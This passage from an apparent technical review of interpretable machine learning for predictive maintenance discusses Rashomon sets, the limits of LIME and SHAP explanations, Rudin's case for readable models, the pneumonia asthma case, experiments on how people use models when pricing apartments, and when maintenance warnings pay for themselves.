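The tolerance θ is the loss of accuracy the user would accept. In Jakubowski and colleagues' results, the best RMSE was 14.8 cycles. With a tolerance of one cycle, the Rashomon set includes every model with an RMSE of up to 15.8 cycles, and all five of their models qualify.

A large set contains many different models, probably including a simple one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove that simpler models exist in the set under certain assumptions, so a user could know that a good simple model exists before searching for it. The important kind of assumption is that the simple models are spread closely enough among the complex ones. For example, suppose every accurate black box has a matching EBM whose forecasts never differ from the black box's by more than one cycle. The EBM's RMSE can then be at most one cycle larger than the black box's, so the EBM must be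 in the set.

Noise in the data makes this more likely. Part of the error in an RUL forecast comes from events that no model could predict from the readings, such as a change in how the operator uses the engine. If the rest of the error is independent of this noise, the two combine as

RMSE² = noise² + avoidable error²

Suppose, for illustration, that the noise in the engine data is 14 cycles. The avoidable error would then be 4.8 cycles for XGBoost, whose RMSE is 14.8, and 6.4 cycles for the EBM, whose RMSE is 15.4. The EBM's avoidable error would be a third larger than XGBoost's, although its RMSE is only 4% larger. If the noise were two cycles, the same avoidable errors would give RMSEs of 5.2 and 6.7, a difference of 29%.

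So noise can bring a simple model into the Rashomon set without making it better at the predictable part of the task. If the operator later installs better sensors that reduce the noise, the black box's advantage may become visible, so the engineer should repeat the comparison. Noise also helps simple models more directly, because they have less capacity than flexible models to learn random patterns in the training data that do not recur on new machines.

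### Where the argument gives no assurance

The argument applies only to models that use the same inputs. On the lathe, sensors recorded three forces and three torques 10,000 times per second, producing 1.5 million readings per channel in the two and a half minutes it took to turn one bar. The researchers summarised each channel in figures such as its average and its strongest frequency before training the EBM. The neural network that nearly tied with the EBM also used those summaries. A deep network trained on the raw signal might find a sign of wear that the summaries omit, and no EBM trained on the summaries could then match it.

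High-order interactions can also leave the set without a readable model. No EBM with pair terms can represent the odd-number alarm for three flags, but a decision tree, another kind of glass box, can do so with eight leaves. With 21 flags, the tree would need about two million leaves. An engineer cannot rule out a milder version of this problem in a real machine before comparing the models.

Which models belong to the Rashomon set also depends on how the user measures loss. If 1% of the trucks in a fleet are about to fail, a model that never gives a warning is 99% accurate. This extremely simple model belongs to the set if the tolerance is one percentage point, but a loss that gives a large weight to missed failures would exclude it. Chang and colleagues found a less extreme form of this problem in GAMs, where models that relied on fewer inputs often had a higher loss for minority classes.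 In maintenance, the failing machines are the minority class.

A large Rashomon set may also contain many readable models that disagree, like Chang and colleagues' three GAMs of the Florida defendants. The engineer would have to choose among them on other grounds, such as whether a model's curve agrees with what is known about wear.

Finally, even when a proof shows that a good simple model exists, someone still has to find it. *General Pitfalls* recommends starting with linear models and decision trees, moving to GAMs and then to more complex models, and measuring the performance of each. A maintenance team should therefore train a well-tuned black box alongside the readable models and test them all on machines whose data was not used to train or tune any of them. The team should count missed failures separately, and it needs enough failures in the test to tell a real difference from chance.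 If the test contains 30 failures, one extra miss lowers the detection rate by more than three percentage points.

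## Can an explanation added after training replace a readable model?

An operator who chooses a black box for its accuracy can still use a separate program to explain its predictions. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, work with any model because they only need to feed it inputs and record the outputs. Such explanations have helped developers find serious faults. They do not replace a readable model, because a short list of scores for the inputs can't show how the prediction would change if an input had a different value, and the scores can depend heavily on the method's settings.

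### LIME: a simple model around one case

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain one truck's warning, the program would take these steps:

1. It makes many copies of the truck's data and changes some of the inputs in each copy at random.
2. It runs the black box on every copy and records the outputs.
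3. It gives each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ is a width that sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. It fits a linear model with only a few inputs to the recorded outputs, so that errors on nearby copies count most.

The weights of this linear model are the explanation. In general, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

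where f is the black box, L measures how badly g imitates f in the neighbourhood π, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

The two-flag alarm shows how much the width matters. Suppose both flags are on, so the alarm is silent. The four possible copies are the original, two with one flag off, and one with both off. If a copy with one change has half the original's weight and the copy with two changes has a quarter, the best linear model gives each flag −0.33. If those weights are a tenth and a hundredth, each flag gets −0.82. If all the copies have equal weight, each flag gets 0. Depending on the width, an engineer could conclude that the flags work against the alarm weakly, strongly or not at all.

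A poor fit gives some warning that the linear explanation may be unfaithful. The linear model accounts for 80% of the variation in the outputs with the narrowest of these neighbourhoods, 20% with the middle one and none with the widest. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no faithful linear explanation may exist if the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the case, so they suggest estimating the fit and showing it to the user.

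They also tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten inputs per prediction, so they knew which inputs mattered. LIME found over 90% of them. This is reassuring, but these models were already readable. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that LIME explanations have several sources of uncertainty. One is the random choice of copies, so two runs on the same truck can give different weights.

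### SHAP: dividing a prediction among the inputs

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) start from a base value, which is the model's average output. They then fix the inputs one at a time at their values for the case in question and record how the expected output changes. In a model with interactions, an input's effect depends on when it is added, as it did in the exclusive-or networks. SHAP averages the effect over all possible orders, using a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in game theory:

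φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the score for input i, n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected output when only those inputs are fixed. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With 21 sensors, each sensor has about a million such sets, so the software usually estimates the scores from a sample.

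The base value and the scores add up exactly to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of scoring inputs has this property and two others: a missing input scores zero, and an input's score doesn't fall if the model changes in a way that never reduces that input's effect.

For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its reading and its average, so an engineer could work it out from the weights without running SHAP. Suppose the pumps in the earlier example average 70 °C and 4 mm/s. The base value is 300 − 140 − 40 = 120 cycles. For the pump at 80 °C and 5 mm/s, temperature scores −20 and vibration −10, which gives the forecast of 90 cycles.

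### What a score of zero means

The scores are harder to interpret when inputs interact. Suppose both flags of the exclusive-or alarm are on, and the baseline is both flags off. The output is 0 with neither flag added, 1 with either flag alone and 0 with both. Each flag comes first in one order and second in the other, so its score is

½[(1 − 0) + (0 − 1)] = 0

Both flags score zero, although switching either one off would sound the alarm.

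The calculation correctly measures how far adding this flag moves the output from its baseline value, averaged over both orders. An engineer who suspects a faulty sensor instead wants to know whether the alarm would sound if that sensor's flag were off, and can find out directly by running the network with the flag off.

The scores for the same silent alarm also change with the baseline:

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score of flag 1 | Score of flag 2 |
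|---|---|---|---|
| Both flags off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only flag 1 on | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average of all four combinations | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Each row correctly divides the difference between the output and its baseline value. An engineer cannot interpret the scores without knowing which baseline the software used.

### Why the scores cannot predict the effect of a change

People often use SHAP to answer "what if" questions. For example, researchers studying clinical trials took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on a trial's survival result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites this study and proves that such conclusions are unsafe in general.

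Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction on the baseline. It is *linear* if, in a model without interactions, each input gets the score it would get from its own part of the model alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for neural networks, have both properties. LIME is not complete, because its linear model may not match the prediction it explains.

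Suppose a model's only input is temperature, and it forecasts 100 cycles at a baseline of 60 °C and 70 cycles at the current 95 °C. Any complete method must give temperature a score of −30. But the forecast might still be falling at 95 °C in one such model and, in another, be rising again after reaching its lowest point at 90 °C. Both models get the same score, so an engineer can't tell from it whether one more degree would raise or lower the forecast.

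Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a test in which a person sees only the scores and must choose between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling. For sufficiently flexible models, including ReLU networks of reasonable size, no way of using the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing. This result also requires the baseline to include values outside the range of changes the person is asking about, which it usually does.

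This is a worst-case result, and a particular maintenance network may behave more simply. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for random polynomials and in experiments on eight datasets of tables and images. The theorem does not apply to linear models. For very small changes, the model's slope at the current reading is a more reliable guide than SHAP.

An EBM without pair terms has the same limitation if the engineer sees only its contributions, because a contribution of −30 cycles from temperature does not show what the contribution would be at 96 °C. The engineer can read that from the temperature curve, which covers every reading and applies to every machine.

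An engineer with a black-box model can produce a similar curve by running the model at many temperatures while holding the other readings fixed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such repeated runs and report that they can outperform more complex explanation methods when the question is precise. But if temperature interacts with other inputs, the curve is correct only for one combination of the other readings, and the engineer needs a new curve for each machine.

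### Correlated sensors

Correlated inputs are another problem for SHAP. In the pump example, the two vibration sensors always give the same reading. When both read 1 mm/s above average, three linear models with weights of −10 and 0, −5 and −5, or −15 and +5 all take 10 cycles off the forecast. If the software treats the sensors as independent, each sensor's SHAP score equals its weight, so the three models get different explanations even though they always make the same forecasts.

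Lundberg and Lee define SHAP differently. Their definition uses the known readings to infer the unknown ones, and they introduce independence as a simplification. Under the full definition, each sensor scores −5 in all three models, because either reading can be inferred from the other. The second sensor therefore gets half the credit even in the model that ignores it. That score describes the information in the readings, but an engineer who wants to know whether a fault in the second sensor would affect the forecast needs the scores based on the model's weights.

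Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem concerns functions with many bends. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for single inputs can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. The two vibration sensors would then share a score of −10 in all three models, which is clearer but doesn't show which sensor each model uses.

Pashami, Nowaczyk and colleagues (2023), in a position paper also called *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, describe how this could affect a forecast of remaining useful life. A model might rely on one sensor when it predicts 30 days and on a correlated sensor when it predicts 29, so the explanation would change sharply although the machine had hardly changed. They suggest that such a model may be unreliable. The explanation method could also be responsible, since they list LIME's sensitivity to small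 changes in the data as one of its main drawbacks.

### Disagreement between methods

Practitioners often see explanations conflict. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most said methods disagreed if they chose different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Nearly all thought the numbers that different methods gave to inputs could not be compared directly.

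Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k inputs that two explanations have in common. If one explanation lists temperature, vibration and pressure, and another lists temperature, vibration and speed, their agreement for k = 3 is two thirds. They tested six methods on four datasets and eight kinds of model, and confirmed that disagreement was common.

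The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The study did not test maintenance engineers, but the same problem arose with Jakubowski and colleagues' engine models, where the importance of each sensor depended on the explanation method.

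Two explanations can disagree and both be right. For the silent two-flag alarm, LIME can correctly give each flag −0.33 while SHAP correctly gives it 0, because LIME estimates a slope in a neighbourhood and SHAP divides up a difference from a baseline. Software presents both as "importance", which is dangerous because a mechanic then has no reason to think that they measure different things.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the black box so that different explanation methods agree more about it. This could reduce some confusion for users, but two methods can agree and still both be misleading.

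### Explaining forecasts for engines and furnaces

In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Remaining Useful Life Estimation*, Baptista, Mishra and colleagues (2024) applied LIME to three recurrent networks (GRUs) trained on FD001, the simplest set of NASA's simulated engines. They used R² to measure how well LIME's linear models reproduced the networks' forecasts. The last three columns are for a single engine.

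| Network | Average R² | R² at cycle 10 | R² at cycle 90 | R² at cycle 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% | 48.2% | 10.7% | 16.5% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 24.0% | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| 3 | 28.1% | 60.5% | 10.2% | 22.8% |

At cycle 90, the explanations did not account for about 90% of the variation in each network's forecasts near that case. A bar chart of the LIME weights would look just as clear as one from a close fit, so a mechanic would not know the fit was poor unless the software also displayed R². Baptista and colleagues conclude that it may be possible to trust LIME explanations if people check their fit and limitations, and by that standard an engineer should ignore most of the explanations here.

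An explanation can also fit well when the forecast is wrong. At cycle 10, network 3 had the best-fitting explanation but the largest forecast error, while network 1's forecast was exactly right.

The study may be unusually unfavourable to LIME. Its networks had an RMSE of about 46 cycles, against 11 to 19 for the published networks on the same engines, although many of the published errors are lower partly because remaining life was capped. The researchers also used the standard neighbourhood width. A narrower width might have improved the fit, as it does for the two-flag alarm, but the explanations would have described only smaller changes in the readings.

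In *Through the Lens of Explainability*, Benguessoum, Lourenço and colleagues used records from seven industrial furnaces to predict the number of runs left before a failure. They explained the forecasts with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a network and divides the output among the inputs. They also measured how much tiny changes to the readings changed the explanations.

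| Network | RMSE (runs) | Average sensitivity of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 36.59 | 0.35 |
| LSTM | 16.89 | 0.78 |
| LSTM with two kinds of attention | 9.59 | 0.80 |

The more accurate networks had less stable explanations, but three networks are too few to establish a general trade-off between accuracy and stability. A stable explanation can also be wrong. For example, a method that attributed every prediction to the same sensor would be perfectly stable, even if the network relied on other sensors. Benguessoum and colleagues also describe the convolutional network's explanations as simpler, but their own figures indicate the opposite, since those explanations spread importance over more inputs.

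Even a correct list of important sensors may not help much in a workshop. Pashami and colleagues write that such lists are rarely helpful in practice, because staff need to locate the fault, judge its consequences, plan the repair and prevent a recurrence. This is their judgement from industrial projects, not an experimental result, but they also report that SHAP and another method helped to trace anomalies in steel rolling mills. The criticism also applies to some readable models, such as EBMs, whose contributions form a list of sensors that a person still has to connect to a fault.

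### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

Rudin (preprint 2018, article 2019) makes a more general argument. If an explanation matched the black box in every case, the two would be the same model for practical purposes, and the operator could discard the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, a user who cannot tell whether the current case is among the other 10% cannot rely on the explanation. Rudin concludes that the user cannot trust the black box either.

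The argument works best against a simple model trained to imitate a black box. Even then, a user can run both models on the current case to check whether they agree, but not whether they agree for the same reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model that used race to approximate COMPAS, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS may have produced similar scores from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

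SHAP scores always add up to the prediction, so they cannot differ from it in this way. Rudin's objection to incomplete explanations applies to them better. In her example, maps of the pixels that a network used looked almost the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The maps showed which pixels the network used but not how it used them. Similarly, two SHAP scores of zero do not show that the alarm depends on whether the flags differ. Rudin adds that an explanation gives people a second model to troubleshoot. If a warning points a mechanic to the wrong part, the fault could be in the network or in the explanation.

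One reply is that an imperfect explanation can still help developers find faults, because they can check what it suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing LIME explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered both times, so a second look may account for some of the change.

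In another of their examples, nobody had planted the fault. A classifier that sorted messages about atheism and Christianity was 94.0% accurate on held-out messages but only 57.3% accurate on web pages collected separately. A version trained without many misleading words scored 88.6% on the messages and 69.0% on the web pages. LIME showed that the first classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism. A maintenance model could make a similar mistake by learning which workshop recorded the data. A readable model would also expose such a mistake, and for every case at once, whereas LIME shows it only in the cases the developer chooses to explain.

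A second reply is that some tasks have no readable model of equal accuracy. Rudin accepts that this is possible but had not met such a case in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy reliability and finance. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

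That experience comes from tabular data with meaningful inputs. A black box may keep a real advantage on raw vibration signals, or where many inputs interact. An operator who needs that advantage can only get an explanation by adding one after training, and even a rough one may be worth having. Pashami and colleagues see merit in both approaches and say that predictive maintenance has had too few honest comparisons between them.

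The remaining reply is that good test results can justify relying on a model, even if nobody can explain it. This challenges the last step of Rudin's argument, since a bad explanation of a network does not make its warnings less accurate. But measuring how often a model misses failures requires recorded failures, which are scarce. If a model catches all 30 failures in a test, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1%, the model would have to catch about 300 failures without a miss.

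A test also justifies relying on a model only under similar conditions. The message classifier passed its first test because the held-out messages contained the same misleading words as the training messages. Hamilton and Ali list poor performance in new environments among the main weaknesses of data-driven maintenance models. A readable model needs testing as well, but engineers can use its structure to help decide what to test. If the part of a temperature curve above 95 °C is based on only a few pumps, an engineer can see this and collect more readings from hot pumps before relying on the forecast.

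## Do people make better decisions when they can read the model?

A readable model can help people find dangerous faults before anyone relies on it, as a study of pneumonia patients shows. There is less evidence that it helps people notice a wrong prediction during use. In experiments with apartment prices, people who could see how a model worked were often worse at correcting its large mistakes. People can also feel surer of a model without using it any better.

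### A dangerous pattern in hospital records

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home. They had records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) reports the results of eight kinds of model, trained on 9,847 of these patients and tested on the other 4,352. The models could use 46 findings, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. One model was a multilayer perceptron with only eight hidden units, but the researchers noted that even in a network this small, it was hard to see what it had learned by inspecting it.

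*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that learned if-then rules. From one dataset, it learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than the average for pneumonia patients. But a model that used this pattern to decide who could stay at home would deny asthma patients the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

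The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they worried because they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more intensive care, and the network might then have treated pregnancy as a sign of low risk. They therefore decided against using the network on patients and chose logistic regression. That model also treated asthma as a sign of low risk, but they could correct this by changing one weight.

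### What the safer choice cost

The loss of accuracy depended on the dataset and the measure. On one dataset, the network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the network would therefore rank them in the wrong order 14% of the time and logistic regression 23%. On the other dataset, the AUCs differed by only about 0.02.

Cooper and colleagues used a measure closer to the decision. They took the patients whom each model rated most likely to survive and counted how many had died. The death rates for the eight models differed by no more than one percentage point, whether this group held 10% or 60% of all patients. One point is still a large difference here, because the rates were all below 1.5% when the group held 30% of patients. In the fifth of patients that the network rated safest, two of about 870 died, fewer than for any other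 model. But the test was too small to separate the models reliably. Cooper and colleagues estimated that showing a difference from logistic regression would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients, depending on the model and the size of the group.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pair terms, like the EBM, on these patients. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put its AUC at roughly 0.86 here, so the additive model probably did about as well as the network.

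### Editing the model

The additive model had 56 graphs, one for each of the 46 findings and each of ten pairs of findings. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care.

The researchers in the 1990s missed these two patterns, although they had readable rules for the same kind of patient. Their rule sets, of 90 to 427 rules each, may have been too long to check properly. When rules disagreed about a patient, the program took a weighted vote, so a person could understand one rule without knowing what the whole set would predict.

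A developer can repair the additive model by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. However, the hospital records contain no asthma patients who stayed at home, so the developer cannot use them to estimate how much asthma should raise the risk. A doctor would have to choose a value. The developer would also need to check the graphs for the patient's number of diseases, which includes asthma, and for wheezing, which may be correlated with it.

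Correcting the model should lower its measured accuracy on the hospital's records, because the asthma patients in them did die less often. The dangerous version would therefore score better in a test on those records. The main safety lesson is that more testing on the same kind of data would not have revealed the problem.

### What one case can establish

The pneumonia study shows that an accurate model can contain a dangerous pattern and that a readable model can expose it. It does not show how often this happens or what share of such patterns people find, and it did not compare patient outcomes under different models.

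People could also see the danger without a readable model. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues warned in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995) that the database contained only hospital patients. Anyone training a model on it had to assume that patients who rarely died in hospital would be just as safe at home. Knowing how the data had arisen was therefore enough to predict this kind of fault, though the asthma rule showed where one was.

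The researchers could also have checked the network directly by running it twice for each patient, once with asthma and once without, and doing the same for every other yes-or-no finding. This would probably have revealed the asthma pattern if the network had learned it, but it could have missed patterns that depended on a combination of findings.

In a talk, Caruana (2017) concluded that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before it is used. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* warns that people who don't use an interpretable model can make bad mistakes. The pneumonia case supports this warning, but one case cannot justify a rule for all of medicine, since a less accurate model can also harm patients. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper (2005) stressed the importance of the highest possible predictive performance.

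The benefit also depends on the size of the model. Caruana and colleagues trained a second additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was about as accurate as boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.783 against 0.784, but it had 4,456 terms. They discussed the six terms that contributed most to the prediction for each of three patients, and did not try to examine the whole model. Such a check could easily miss a dangerous pattern elsewhere in the model.

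The same fault could arise in maintenance. Suppose mechanics inspect old compressors every week and new ones once a year. The old compressors might fail less often on the road, and a model would predict lower risk for older compressors. If the operator cancelled inspections based on those predictions, the old compressors would lose the maintenance that had kept them working. An engineer who saw the model's curve for age would have good reason to ask about the inspection schedule.

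### Four experiments with apartment prices

The pneumonia researchers were looking for faults in a model, but a person who uses a model every day has to decide whether to accept each prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues studied such decisions in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public and registered their hypotheses in advance.

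Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same eight facts about each. The two models gave the same predictions for all but one apartment, so differences in people's decisions came almost entirely from how the researchers presented the model.

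The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, participants with a model judged 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual because they had one bedroom but two or three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predictions for these two apartments were much too high.

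A second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the country. The table expresses each difference in standard deviations, calculated from the paper's test statistics. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Comparison | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the model's prediction | Two visible weights against all other displays | 0.9 lower | 1.0 lower |
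| Distance from the prediction, ordinary apartments | Two visible weights against eight hidden ones | Under 0.1, not significant | Under 0.1, not significant |
| Distance from the prediction, three-bathroom apartment | Visible against hidden weights | 0.2 smaller | 0.3 smaller |

People who saw the simple model's weights were much better at guessing what it would predict, but this did not improve their decisions. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's predictions than by adjusting them. People who could see the simple model's weights adjusted its predictions about as much as people who used the complex model with its weights hidden. The researchers had designed the first experiment to detect a difference of at least $50,000, so they could have missed a smaller benefit.

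On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its prediction than people who couldn't, and staying close was a mistake. On the two-bathroom apartment, people who were shown any model gave worse estimates than people who were shown none, and those who could see the weights did worst.

### Why seeing the weights may have hurt

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. The extra numbers may have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. People who could see the weights had also just guessed the model's prediction fairly accurately, so they had too high a number in mind when they gave their own estimate. People who could not see the weights tended to guess that the model's prediction would be lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the unusual layout.

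In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated all the prices before they saw any model. This time, those who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the two bad predictions. The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Suppose a mechanic expects a pump to last 60 cycles, a model forecasts 40, and the mechanic settles on 45. The mechanic has moved 15 of the 20 cycles toward the forecast, so the weight of advice is 0.75. In the experiment, the weight of advice did not differ significantly between the simple, visible model and the complex, hidden one. People also gave a hidden model about the same weight when the researchers labelled it "Human Expert".

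The fourth experiment had 800 participants and left out the step of guessing the model's prediction. Again, people who saw the weights stayed closer to two bad predictions, by about 0.35 standard deviations. Those guesses therefore cannot fully explain the effect, which makes distraction a more plausible explanation.

Half of the participants in this experiment also saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, seeing the weights made no difference for one of the two apartments. For the other, people who saw the weights still stayed about 0.16 standard deviations closer to the model's prediction. This difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is too uncertain to show that the harm had disappeared.

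The message clearly helped, whether or not people could see the weights. But it appeared only on the two apartments where the model was badly wrong. A real automatic detector would sometimes flag ordinary cases and miss strange ones, and people might learn to ignore its warnings.

Showing more of the model did not help either. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices. The researchers noticed this only after the experiments, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparisons. It is still a reason to be cautious about showing a mechanic every graph of an EBM, since an EBM for the 11 truck figures could have about 20 graphs, each with more detail than a single weight.

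The participants were not experts, had little at stake, and used one kind of model for one task. An expert might notice an odd prediction that a member of the public would miss. The researchers could see from the visible weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they chose the unusual apartments for that reason. The same weights helped experts who were looking for a fault but not members of the public who were estimating prices. The experiments cannot show whether expertise or the task made the difference.

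### Confidence and correct use

In the first experiment, people given the simple, visible model were more confident in its predictions than people given the complex, hidden one, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they did not follow the predictions more closely. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was smaller and not significant. Asking staff only whether they trust a model would therefore tell a company little about how they use it.

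Higher confidence is not always desirable either. The LIME explanations of the deliberately bad husky classifier were useful because they made students trust it less.

Technical training does not prevent misplaced confidence. Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use displays from additive models and SHAP, and Pashami and colleagues cite the study as evidence that data scientists trust such tools too much and misuse them. So an engineer who is comfortable with an EBM's curves may still need someone else to check the conclusions.

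### Testing readable models in a workshop

One argument for readable models in maintenance is that they could help staff find the faulty part. Gama and colleagues recount a well-known story about a train that entered the workshop after an alarm in its compressed-air unit. Staff replaced the wrong part, and the train returned a few hours later with the same fault. The alarm was correct and would have counted toward the model's accuracy, but the repair failed. An explanation that pointed to the right component might have prevented this. A single story cannot show how often explanations would prevent such mistakes, or whether the staff would have followed one.

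Gama et al. and Pashami et al. both argue that a maintenance system's success depends more on what operators do after a warning than on how accurate the warning is. This is plausible, although a correct repair still requires a warning in time. Pashami et al. also wrote in 2023 that researchers and practitioners had not yet agreed on which explanations are relevant to maintenance, and that establishing their usefulness would take significant work.

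Neither the pneumonia study nor the apartment experiments can establish whether mechanics make better decisions when they can read the model. Unlike the people who estimated apartment prices, a mechanic can open the machine and check, but may have many alarms to deal with and little time to study a graph.

An operator could test this by showing the model's reasons with a random half of its warnings. The operator would count how often staff repaired the right part at the first attempt, and ask about their confidence separately. If the reasons raised the share of correct repairs from 70% to 80%, the test would need about 290 warnings in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A single metro train with a few failures in six months would take decades to produce that many warnings, so the operator would need a large fleet or a training workshop with planted faults.

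The test should include some wrong warnings, such as one caused by a broken temperature sensor, because in the apartment experiments people who saw the model's weights were often worse at correcting its large mistakes. The test could also compare ways of presenting the model. For example, one group of mechanics might write down their own diagnosis before seeing the forecast, since visible weights did no measurable harm when people had made their own estimates first.

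## When does a safety-relevant system need a readable model?

Few operators will run a workshop trial before choosing a model, so most have to rely on what failures cost and what regulators require. On cost alone, a readable model is better when its explanations save more on repairs than its extra missed failures cost, which becomes harder to achieve as failures get more expensive. Neither the aviation regulators' published plans nor the EU AI Act requires a glass-box model. Under both, testing, monitoring and independent checks are also ways to show that a system is safe.

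### When warnings pay for themselves

Hughes, Perinpanayagam and Ball (2025), in *Cost-Efficiency and Cost-Effectiveness of XAI in Predictive Maintenance*, worked out when predictive maintenance saves money. Let f be the cost of an unexpected failure and m the cost of the maintenance that prevents it. Each correct warning saves f − m, and each false alarm wastes m. With TP correct warnings and FP false alarms, the model pays for itself if

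TP × (f − m) > FP × m

Adding TP × m to both sides, then dividing by f and by the total number of warnings, gives

m/f < TP / (TP + FP)

The right-hand side is the model's precision, the share of its warnings that are correct. If maintenance costs a fifth as much as a failure, more than one warning in five has to be correct.

This version assumes that staff carry out the full maintenance after every warning, but they would often inspect the part first. If an inspection costs a fraction λ of the maintenance, a false alarm wastes only λm, and the limit becomes TP / (TP + λFP). For example, a model that gives 40 correct warnings and 60 false ones has a precision of 0.4, so it loses money if maintenance costs half as much as a failure. If an inspection costs a tenth of the maintenance, the limit rises to 40/46, or about 0.87, and the model saves money.

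The rule applies to all of a model's warnings together, so a model can pass even if some of its warnings lose money. Suppose maintenance costs a fifth of a failure, and a model gives 100 warnings that are 60% correct and 100 weaker ones that are 5% correct. Its overall precision is 32.5%, above the required 20%. But after maintenance costs, the strong warnings save the cost of 40 failures, while the weak ones lose the cost of 15. The operator should raise the alarm threshold until every warning has a chance of failure above m/f.

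Hughes and colleagues applied the rule to published results on faults in a car engine. For one fault, a neural network found every case and raised only three false alarms, giving it a precision of 0.9986, compared with 0.647 for a linear model. Using the network therefore saves money if maintenance costs less than 99.86% of a failure, while using the linear model saves money only if maintenance costs less than 64.7% of a failure.

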